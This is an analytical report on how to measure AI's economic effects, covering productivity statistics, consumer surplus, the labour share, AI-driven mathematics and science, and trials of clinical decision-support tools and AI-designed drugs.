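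Asking firms directly avoids some of this difficulty. *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) argues that AI probably does not yet explain the American productivity gains, citing a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. But executives may misjudge AI's effects, as the programmers in METR's study misjudged their own speed.

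### The productivity J-curve

Many economists who expect large benefits explain the weak evidence with the productivity J-curve. To benefit from AI, firms have to train staff and redesign their work. This is investment, but statisticians rarely count it as output, so measured productivity at first falls below true productivity and later rises above it.

Suppose a firm employs 100 people who each produce 100 units a year. Ten of them spend the first year redesigning the firm's work around AI instead of producing units. Statisticians would count an office if the ten had built one, but they don't count the redesign, so measured output falls from 10,000 units to 9,000 and measured productivity falls by 10%. If the redesign is worth 1,000 units, the firm has really produced as much as before.

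The next year, all 100 people return to production and make 11,000 units with the new methods. Measured output per person rises by 22%, from 90 units to 110, although true output rises by only 10%. The accounts also overstate total factor productivity, because some of the gain is a return on the redesign, which they don't include among the firm's assets.

Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that earlier technologies could depress measured productivity for well over a decade. American factories were also slow to electrify. They began in the 1890s, but according to Rinehart's (2026) Senate committee testimony, electric power did not overtake steam until around 1920, and the transition lasted into the 1940s.

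The computer boom was also hard to recognise while it was happening. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of fast productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability was 57% using labour productivity and 21% using total factor productivity. With data only up to 1997, the results were similarly uncertain, although the boom had already begun.

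The J-curve is plausible, but people can use it to explain away almost any disappointing figure. It also fits poorly with Brynjolfsson's claim that the harvest phase has begun, because measured total factor productivity should grow quickly in that phase, and up to mid-2026 it did not. If the United States is still in the investment phase, the J-curve can explain the weak total factor productivity but not the fast growth in output per hour.

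Uncounted investment reduces measured growth only while it is rising as a share of the economy. For the theory to account for one percentage point of hidden growth a year over three years, this investment would have to rise by 1% of GDP each year and reach 3%, or about $1 trillion a year. That is more than the $840 billion a year Furman reports for data centres and their equipment. If it were all staff time, it would take up about 6% of all paid working hours, which surveys of firms should be able to detect.

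### Frey's argument that the gain will disappoint

In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Frey (2026) expects AI to have a small effect on productivity, for a reason that would not go away with time. Unlike a spreadsheet doing arithmetic, AI can make plausible errors. Like Catalini and colleagues, Frey expects the work of checking for them, which he calls a "verification tax", to limit the gain.

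The difficulty of checking AI's work explains why gains vary so much between jobs. Customer-service answers are fairly standard and easy to judge, and Frey cites a study in which AI raised customer-service productivity by 14%. He contrasts this with the slowdown in METR's first trial, where the work was harder to check. Frey also warns that firms may hire fewer junior staff because AI can write first drafts, and may later lack experts to check those drafts.

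The argument is less convincing as a forecast. METR's later, less reliable data suggest that programmers with newer tools had become faster. Better models may also need less checking, unless firms use them for riskier work. An agent that moves money needs closer supervision than a chatbot that drafts a letter, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

Frey's evidence on the national economy is also weaker than it looks. He says labour productivity grew by 0.2% over a year, but that figure appears to be the San Francisco Fed's measure of growth in total factor productivity, adjusted for utilisation. Labour productivity grew by 2.5% between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

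Frey's account and the J-curve both predict weak national figures at first. They lead to different expectations about what researchers would find inside firms.

| Evidence to collect | If the J-curve is right | If the effect is simply small |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of firms several years after adoption | Dips, then pulls ahead of similar firms | Stays close to that of similar firms |
| Time spent on training and reorganising | Large, with gains afterwards | Small, or large with no gains afterwards |
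| Where gains appear | Mostly in firms that have reorganised | Mostly in work that is easy to check |
| Productivity after counting the hidden investment | Already growing faster | Still growing slowly |

McElheran and colleagues found the dip and later recovery among American manufacturers, but those firms used older, specialised systems. Similar data on firms that adopted language models in 2023 and 2024 would be the most useful evidence. Comparing them with firms that adopted in 2026 could show whether better models bring larger gains after the same number of years, as long as researchers allow for differences between early and late adopters.

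### The value of free AI tools to households

GDP mostly measures what people pay for, so a free chatbot adds little to it however useful it is. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this missing value, which economists call consumer surplus. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for money. Each person received one randomly chosen offer between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who refused at each price, and took the area under it as the average monthly value per user:

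yearly value = average monthly value × number of users × 12

In March 2026, the average consumer surplus was $124.50 a month per user. With about 115 million adult users in the United States, that came to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure at $183 billion for July 2026. Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), earlier estimated $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for the main AI companies.

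These totals depend on a minority of users who value AI highly. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be only $16 billion. The researchers counted no value above $500 a month. If the fitted curve continued beyond that point, the published average and median imply that a $1,000 limit would raise the average to about $200. The total is therefore very uncertain, although changes between surveys are more reliable because the limit stayed the same.

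The offers were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they really have to give something up. The method measures what users want rather than what is good for them, so it would miss any harm to their mood or relationships that they do not take into account.

Between July 2025 and March 2026, the total rose by $56 billion. About $31 billion of this came from a higher average value per user, $20 billion from additional users, and $5 billion from the interaction of the two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the rise unsurprising, given how much models had improved. But Nguyen reports that value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, while models continued to improve. The latest growth therefore came entirely from additional users.

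Better models may still have brought benefits, because newer users may value AI less than existing ones and pull the average down. The earlier rise does not show that better models brought benefits either. Existing surveys cover only the loss of every AI tool at once. To measure the benefit of better models, researchers could ask people how much money they would want for going back to last year's model for a month.

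In *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026), researchers at the Philadelphia Fed and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, value free services at what they cost to provide. They find that counting all free consumer content, including television, websites and AI, would have added 0.22 percentage points a year to GDP growth between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 points a year between 1995 and 2022. They think AI is the likely reason for the difference.

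Nakamura and colleagues' method partly assumes that better models bring more benefit. To convert spending into a quantity of AI services, they use a price index that falls by 41% a year. It falls so fast partly because they base it in part on the size of training datasets, which have doubled every eight months. A model trained on twice as much data may be better, but it does not necessarily give a household twice as much value.

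### The share of income paid to workers

National statistics also show how businesses divide their income between workers and owners. In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. Over the year, hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4%.

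How much of the decline AI explains is unknown, but its direct effect so far is probably small. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. Even if AI had replaced the workers in all of that work and owners had kept all the wages saved, the workers' share would have fallen by only about 0.7 percentage points. Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects on the labour market, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers.

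AI may also have reduced the share indirectly by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power. Profits per unit of output at corporations outside finance rose 18.7% over the year, but the bureau's figures do not separate companies that sell AI from the rest.

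## Testing the gain in scientific research

Faster research could become AI's most important economic effect, but it would take years to show up in national statistics. After inflation, American incomes are 18 to 20 times as high as in 1870, and Americans live about 35 years longer. In *AI in Research & Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) attributes both gains mainly to people finding new ways of doing things, and asks whether AI can speed that up.

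AI that only makes existing work cheaper would enlarge the economy once, but AI that speeds up discovery could raise the rate of growth. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, raising growth to 3% would leave output 10% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and 34% higher after thirty. A one-off gain of 10% would still leave output only 10% higher after thirty years. Economists call a technology that speeds up discovery in this way an invention of a method of invention. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) expect a durable acceleration of productivity growth if AI turns out to be one. Medicine and energy would also benefit, since both depend on research.

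Growth might not stay higher, though. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, a one-time doubling of the pace of research speeds up progress only for a while. Korinek and colleagues found only a small effect on research by 2030, but that result comes largely from how they modelled research spending, so looking at research itself is better.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

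Results have risen most steeply in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives an older baseline. About half of the notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia were still open 100 years after they were proposed. At that rate, if there were 100 open problems, mathematicians would settle one roughly every year and a half.

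Recent results address some of the best-known problems in the field. In November 2026, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. That month, OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected it to reach 2.

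Solving a famous problem does not always bring a practical benefit. For example, the exponent of matrix multiplication describes how the work grows as matrices become very large, and a method with a lower exponent can still be slower at the sizes people use.

Better models are the most likely cause of the surge. By early August 2026, OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems that nobody had made progress on for at least a decade. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at an existing model's prices, while Willison (2026) understood this as the cost of each. At either price, lack of money is unlikely to explain why earlier models had not solved the problems. But Willison also points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had tried and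 failed to solve, so the model's success rate is unknown.

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof. Researchers write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic and results already proved. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a result on each attempt. Over 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one valid proof, and nobody has to read the failures. If a mathematician needed a week to check each attempt, checking all 500 would take almost ten years.

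The ease of checking proofs also explains why the gain can come so suddenly. At a success rate of 0.01% per attempt, 500 attempts would find a proof only 5% of the time. A model that raises the rate to 1% still fails on nearly every attempt, but 500 attempts would then find a proof about 99% of the time.

A computer can't decide whether a problem was worth solving, or whether its formal version captures what mathematicians meant. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some ambiguous, and Bloom, who lists them online, had to work out the most sensible version of each. Counts of solved problems also need checking. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone noticing.

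Famous problems are also a small part of theorists' work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make progress. The researchers concluded that agents can already do much of the ordinary theoretical research in areas like theirs, but they had not reviewed enough of the output to say how much of it is correct. Even in theoretical research, human review can become the bottleneck once agents produce whole papers instead of answers to well-defined questions.

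### Experiments and checking in other sciences

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. A chemist who wants to know whether a proposed compound works has to make it and test it.

Codreanu and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, catalogued more than 2,600 specialised models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they reported saving just under seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, saving seven hours would allow about a fifth more work.

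That estimate relies on scientists judging their own time, which METR's programmers did badly. Checking also uses up some of the gain. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that 88% of the scientists spend more than a tenth of their saved time checking AI's output, and nearly half spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours do not already allow for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking has only about five left.

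The survey also found that 44% of scientists thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and one of them turns out to be right. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses the scientists generate, the backlog grows but they still make one discovery a month. If AI also helps them choose which hypotheses to test, so that two of the ten are right, they make two discoveries a month with the same number of experiments.

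A growing backlog therefore does not show that scientists have many good ideas waiting. Codreanu suspects that most of the ideas are plausible enough to investigate, but the survey did not measure their quality. He is optimistic that AI can help rank them. Laboratories could test this by having a model rank hypotheses before the experiments and comparing its choices with those of experienced scientists. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger models would show whether more capable models rank hypotheses better.

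More laboratory capacity would help as well. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests expanding contract research organisations, which already run experiments for biotechnology firms, so that they can also test ideas from AI. According to the paper, fields are likely to speed up at different rates, depending on how well they remove such bottlenecks.

Some of the largest gains in science have come from specialised models, which makes it harder to credit those gains to frontier AI. Working out a protein's shape used to take months or years in the laboratory. In July 2021, predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins from Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 became freely available, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general-purpose models mostly for analysis, programming and writing, and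 specialised models for predictions in their own field. A better general-purpose model may still make the specialised ones more useful, for example by writing the code that runs them.

Much of what scientists do with general-purpose models is further from discovery. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. In a survey for the same study, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that the 250 respondents were answering a hypothetical question about the next ten years, so the result is not evidence that discovery has sped up.

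### Estimates of doubled and fifteenfold output

News reports in November 2026 suggested that AI could double scientific output in some fields, or multiply it fifteenfold. The figures come from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, the researchers divided science into 7,262 tasks and also surveyed 528 academics. They estimated that if scientists made full use of current AI, it could take over 27% to 52% of the hours that go into new research, with a median of 38%. Output would then be 2.02 times as high in statistics and 1.96 times as high in computer science.

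The fifteenfold figure assumes much more capable AI. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports that the figure applies to computer science and statistics if AI does all the work that doesn't require physical activity. In chemistry and biology, output would only triple or quadruple, because experiments would still take people's time.

A model that Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, published a year earlier explains how such multiples arise. A laboratory with a fixed budget gives each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. Compared with a laboratory that uses only people, research speeds up by a factor of

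[s × C^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here s is the share of tasks AI does, C is the amount of work a dollar buys from AI divided by the amount it buys from a person, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, σ is zero. If AI is also practically free, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − s), so output doubles when AI does half of the tasks.

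Anthropic's figures are close to this simplest case. Doubling output in statistics would require AI to take on half of the hours, which is within the range the study reports. A fifteenfold increase would leave people with about 7% of the work, and a three- or fourfold increase would leave them with a quarter to a third.

The table shows how much faster research would be under different assumptions.

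| Share of tasks AI does | Fixed proportions, AI 10 times as cheap | Fixed proportions, AI free | Elasticity 0.5, AI 10 times as cheap | Elasticity 0.5, AI free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times | 4.2 times | 16 times |
| 93% | 6.1 times | 14 times | 7.5 times | 204 times |

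If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, AI that does 38% of them brings nearly all of its possible benefit once it is ten times as cheap as a person. AI that is equally cheap but does 93% of the tasks brings less than half of its possible benefit. Improving AI therefore keeps adding to the benefit in fields where it can do almost everything, while in laboratory sciences the gain soon levels off unless AI can take on new tasks. In Jones's model, as in Hulten's theorem, a small improvement in AI adds benefit only in proportion to AI's share of spending.

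The highest estimates are also the least certain. If AI does 93% of the tasks for free, output is 14 times as high with an elasticity of zero and 204 times as high with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI still costs a tenth as much as a person, output is less than eight times as high even with the higher elasticity.

The estimate for current AI may be too high as well. The seven hours a week that scientists reported to Codreanu and colleagues are about 17% of a 40-hour week, less than half of Anthropic's median. One reason may be that scientists don't yet use AI for everything it can do. Computer scientists make up only 4.3% of researchers worldwide but account for 32.7% of the research sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which suggests that other fields could use AI more. Time spent checking AI's work could also explain some of the gap. If AI took over half of a statistician's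 hours and checking used up a quarter of the time saved, output would rise by 60% instead of doubling.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to the hope of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific work is routine, AI can speed up research at most tenfold, which the paper describes as consistent with that hope. But a tenfold speedup requires routine work to take no time. If AI makes routine work ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about five times as fast, and a century of progress takes 19 years.

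### More papers and narrower research

All these calculations count every study as equally valuable. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) called the limit a stopgap in response to AI and described a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

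This does not show that science is progressing twice as fast, or that most of the additional papers are worthless. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes at least five ways of measuring research productivity and finds that they do not rise and fall together. A better check would be to follow a sample of papers for several years and record how many of their findings other scientists could reproduce or use.

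AI may also change which questions scientists study. Hao and colleagues examined 41 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024). Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the range of topics scientists collectively studied shrank by 4.63%, as work with AI moved towards areas with plenty of data.

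Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the difference in papers does not measure its effect. Much of the study period also came before ChatGPT, and the study leaves out mathematics and computer science, where frontier models have achieved the most. Computer science may be narrowing for separate reasons. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes research by Lu and colleagues suggesting that each major AI breakthrough draws attention to the winning approach and away from alternatives.

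Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2, by contrast, increased basic research on proteins whose shape had been unknown, compared with proteins that scientists already understood better (cited in Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026, *Bridging Distant Ideas*). The tool supplied data where there had been none, so researchers had less reason to stay with familiar proteins.

In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, most scientists said AI had given them more insights from other disciplines, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. If many scientists consult similar models, they may also make similar mistakes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a study in which the errors of frontier models from four companies were strongly correlated (above 0.8) in chemistry and physics. This supports the warning by Catalini and colleagues about using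 AI to check AI's work.

Economists disagree about whether more capable AI will make research more adventurous. In Joshua Gans's models, weak AI mainly makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, and only sufficiently capable AI leads scientists to explore new ones. Bazzichi and colleagues predict nearly the reverse for companies. They expect firms to attempt bolder combinations of ideas at first, as AI takes over more research tasks. Beyond a certain point, competitors would replace each new product so quickly that a bold project would no longer earn enough to justify the risk, and firms would turn to small improvements.

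The disagreement is partly about who does the research, because a university mathematician does not lose a monopoly when someone else publishes a better theorem. If Bazzichi and colleagues are right, companies will probably become more cautious in their research first in industries where AI has shortened the time a new product stays ahead of its rivals. Public funding for long and risky projects would then become more valuable as AI improves.

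## Testing the gain in health and mental wellbeing

Discoveries in biology improve health only once they become treatments and reach the right patients. Frontier AI could help with both by speeding up drug design and advising doctors and patients. Many people also talk to chatbots when they are lonely or distressed, which can improve or harm their health.

Evidence about health comes at four levels, and each leaves out something that the next one measures.

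| Level of evidence | Typical measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Share of correct diagnoses | Whether anyone acts on the answer |
| Decisions | Errors in diagnosis or treatment plans | Whether patients recover |
| Patient outcomes | Symptoms, treatment failure | Whether the benefit lasts |
| Length and quality of life | Deaths, years in good health | Little, but trials must be large and long |

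A large gain on test cases can become a small one for patients. Suppose clinicians misdiagnose 100 patients, and a model would diagnose 80 of them correctly. If clinicians accept its advice half the time, 40 more patients get the right diagnosis. If that changes the outcome for one in five of them, eight patients are better off. A model that gets 90 right would help only one more patient, while persuading clinicians to accept all the correct advice from the first model would help eight more.

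### Diagnosis on test cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and decide when they have enough information to make a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

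The study also supports the forecast more directly than most, because Microsoft ran the same system with different models. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. Microsoft's method of coordinating the agents improved results further, though Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that this was limited in emergency cases.

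All of this evidence comes from test cases. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally refer such hard cases to specialists. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients talk to MAI-DxO and researchers compare its assessments with those of physicians. That study would test the system on real patients, but it would not measure whether they recover sooner because of it.

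Other comparisons had similar results. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists eight studies of models from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1, and AI working alone outscored physicians in every one. Most used tidy written cases, but one included 76 real emergency patients, for whom o1 gave an exact or nearly exact diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians. But knowledge and safety do not always improve together. In a test of 31 models on real requests for specialist advice, recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases, and a model's safety was only moderately related to its medical knowledge scores.

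### Whether better models help doctors more

If doctors used AI perfectly, they would do at least as well as the AI alone. How close they come can be expressed as a share of the possible gain:

share captured = (doctors with AI − doctors alone) / (AI alone − doctors alone)

Three of the studies in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* report all three scores. So does *RareLens* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing and treating rare diseases.

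| Task | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (2024) | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Treatment and care decisions (2025) | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Hard published cases (2025) | Google's PaLM 2, adapted for medicine | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Rare diseases, from diagnosis to care (2026) | RareLens | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% | 45% |

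These shares are not higher in later studies. Doctors using GPT-4 captured almost none of the gain in one trial and almost all of it in another, so differences between tasks could easily hide any effect of better models. The 91% also reflects the small possible gain from GPT-4 on that task, which was only eight percentage points. In a later test of similar decisions, o1 scored 89% and physicians 34%, a possible gain of 55 points. That study did not test doctors working with o1, but if they had still scored 43%, they would have captured only 16% of the gain.

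Some evidence suggests that the gap will widen as models improve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Most of the systems were older than today's frontier models, but the pattern has persisted in medicine. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) examined 8,723 judgements by clinicians in six settings. In every setting, clinicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

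One cause is that doctors often keep a wrong diagnosis after seeing a better one. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it in 35% to 47% of cases after receiving AI advice. Physicians also switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, though less often. Merali found a similar ceiling on quality in office work.

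How doctors use AI may matter as much as which model they have. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and others saw it afterwards. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

In most of these studies, somebody had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work. The scores for AI alone depend on this work, but the comparison does not count it, so it would be premature to conclude that doctors should step aside. None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to an older or a newer model, so they do not directly test whether better models help doctors more.

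### Patients' outcomes at clinics in Kenya

The best evidence on what happens to patients comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years' training and often work without a doctor. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that reads an officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes.

In an early study of decisions across 39,849 visits, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to OpenAI, which took part in the study. OpenAI attributes the result partly to a capable model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the paper on the study, describes two earlier systems at Penda. The first used fixed decision trees, which could not handle the variety of cases officers saw. The second used a language model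 but gave feedback only when an officer asked for it. The version in the study differed in both design and model, so comparing the versions does not isolate the effect of capability.

A randomised trial then measured whether patients recovered. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, and about half of the officers had AI Consult, running on GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

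The raw percentages are misleading because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23%, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. For the whole group, they estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

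A more capable model could not have changed this result by much. Treatment failed for only about 20 patients in 1,000, so even a perfect tool could have prevented no more failures than that. GPT-4o's advice was also mostly good. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%, and the experts considered most of their decisions about it unjustified. The review did not cover problems that GPT-4o missed, and a better model might have noticed some of them, but officers would still have had to act on its warnings.

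Getting officers to accept more advice helps only if the advice is sound. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 of them, and officers included 67 of those recommendations in their final notes. In 118 visits, the tool led officers to remove a risk that had been in their original notes. A model that made fewer harmful recommendations would be an improvement, because officers adopted more than half of the harmful ones.

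The trial was too small to measure rare but important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer said the tool alerted her to an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Agweyu and colleagues cite calculations that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients. The tool can also be worthwhile without improving health, because the model cost $0.04 per patient while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15.

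Officers with AI wrote better notes, and experts reading them more often judged the diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But the trial found no difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or in how they managed high blood pressure. AI may improve clinicians' notes more than the care they give. If so, the fall in errors in the earlier study would also look larger than it was.

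*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) checked for this problem at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic then examined the same patients and judged both plans without knowing which was which. They saw little or no improvement in the revised plans, although academic physicians who only read the notes preferred them.

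AI can save lives in other settings. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which a specialised model analysed heart tracings and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. Most of the benefit was among patients the model had flagged. The model had only one function, but it was used for patients who were often in danger, and its warnings helped physicians decide whom to check first. Frontier models may need to be used in similar ways before their diagnostic skill improves survival.

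### Members of the public asking about symptoms

People who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to catch its mistakes or their own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and whether to seek care. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or whatever that person would normally use at home. The results are evidence about the decisions people make, although the participants were not really ill.

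When the models received the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, which was less often than participants without a chatbot. People with and without a chatbot were about equally accurate in deciding whether to seek care, and most chose wrongly.

The gain disappeared in two steps. Participants often left out important symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of conversations. Participants then failed to pick out the relevant condition, because the models made 2.2 suggestions on average and only a third of these were correct. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

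Llama 3 scored highest when tested alone, naming a relevant condition 99% of the time, but it did so in only 67% of conversations with participants. Command R+ scored lowest alone, at 91%, and highest in conversation, at 73%, though the difference in conversation could be due to chance. Scores on medical exam questions were also largely unrelated to how well participants did. For this use, asking good questions and giving a clear recommendation may matter more than medical knowledge. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at both.

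Even when models are tested without human users, their progress in judging how urgently someone needs care has been uneven. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement in newer ones. The most accurate, o1-mini, got 78% right. Results also depend on how researchers ask the question. One study reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that changing only the required answer format could move a model's success on a single case from 0% to 100%. Comparing an old model with a new one is therefore informative only if both answer in the same format, preferably one that patients use.

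### Rentosertib and the time it takes to develop a drug

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company calls its current trial the first Phase 3 trial of a drug created with generative AI. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and Phase 3 trials test whether it works in larger groups.

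AJMC gives the durations of the early stages, and company announcements and trade reports date the later ones.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the search for a target to a drug candidate | 18 months |
| From candidate to the end of the first human tests | 12 months |
| Phase 2a, from its launch in China to first results | About a year and a half |
| From those results to the first Phase 3 patient (September 2026) | Nearly two years |
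| From the first Phase 3 patient to approval, if all goes well | Three to four years |

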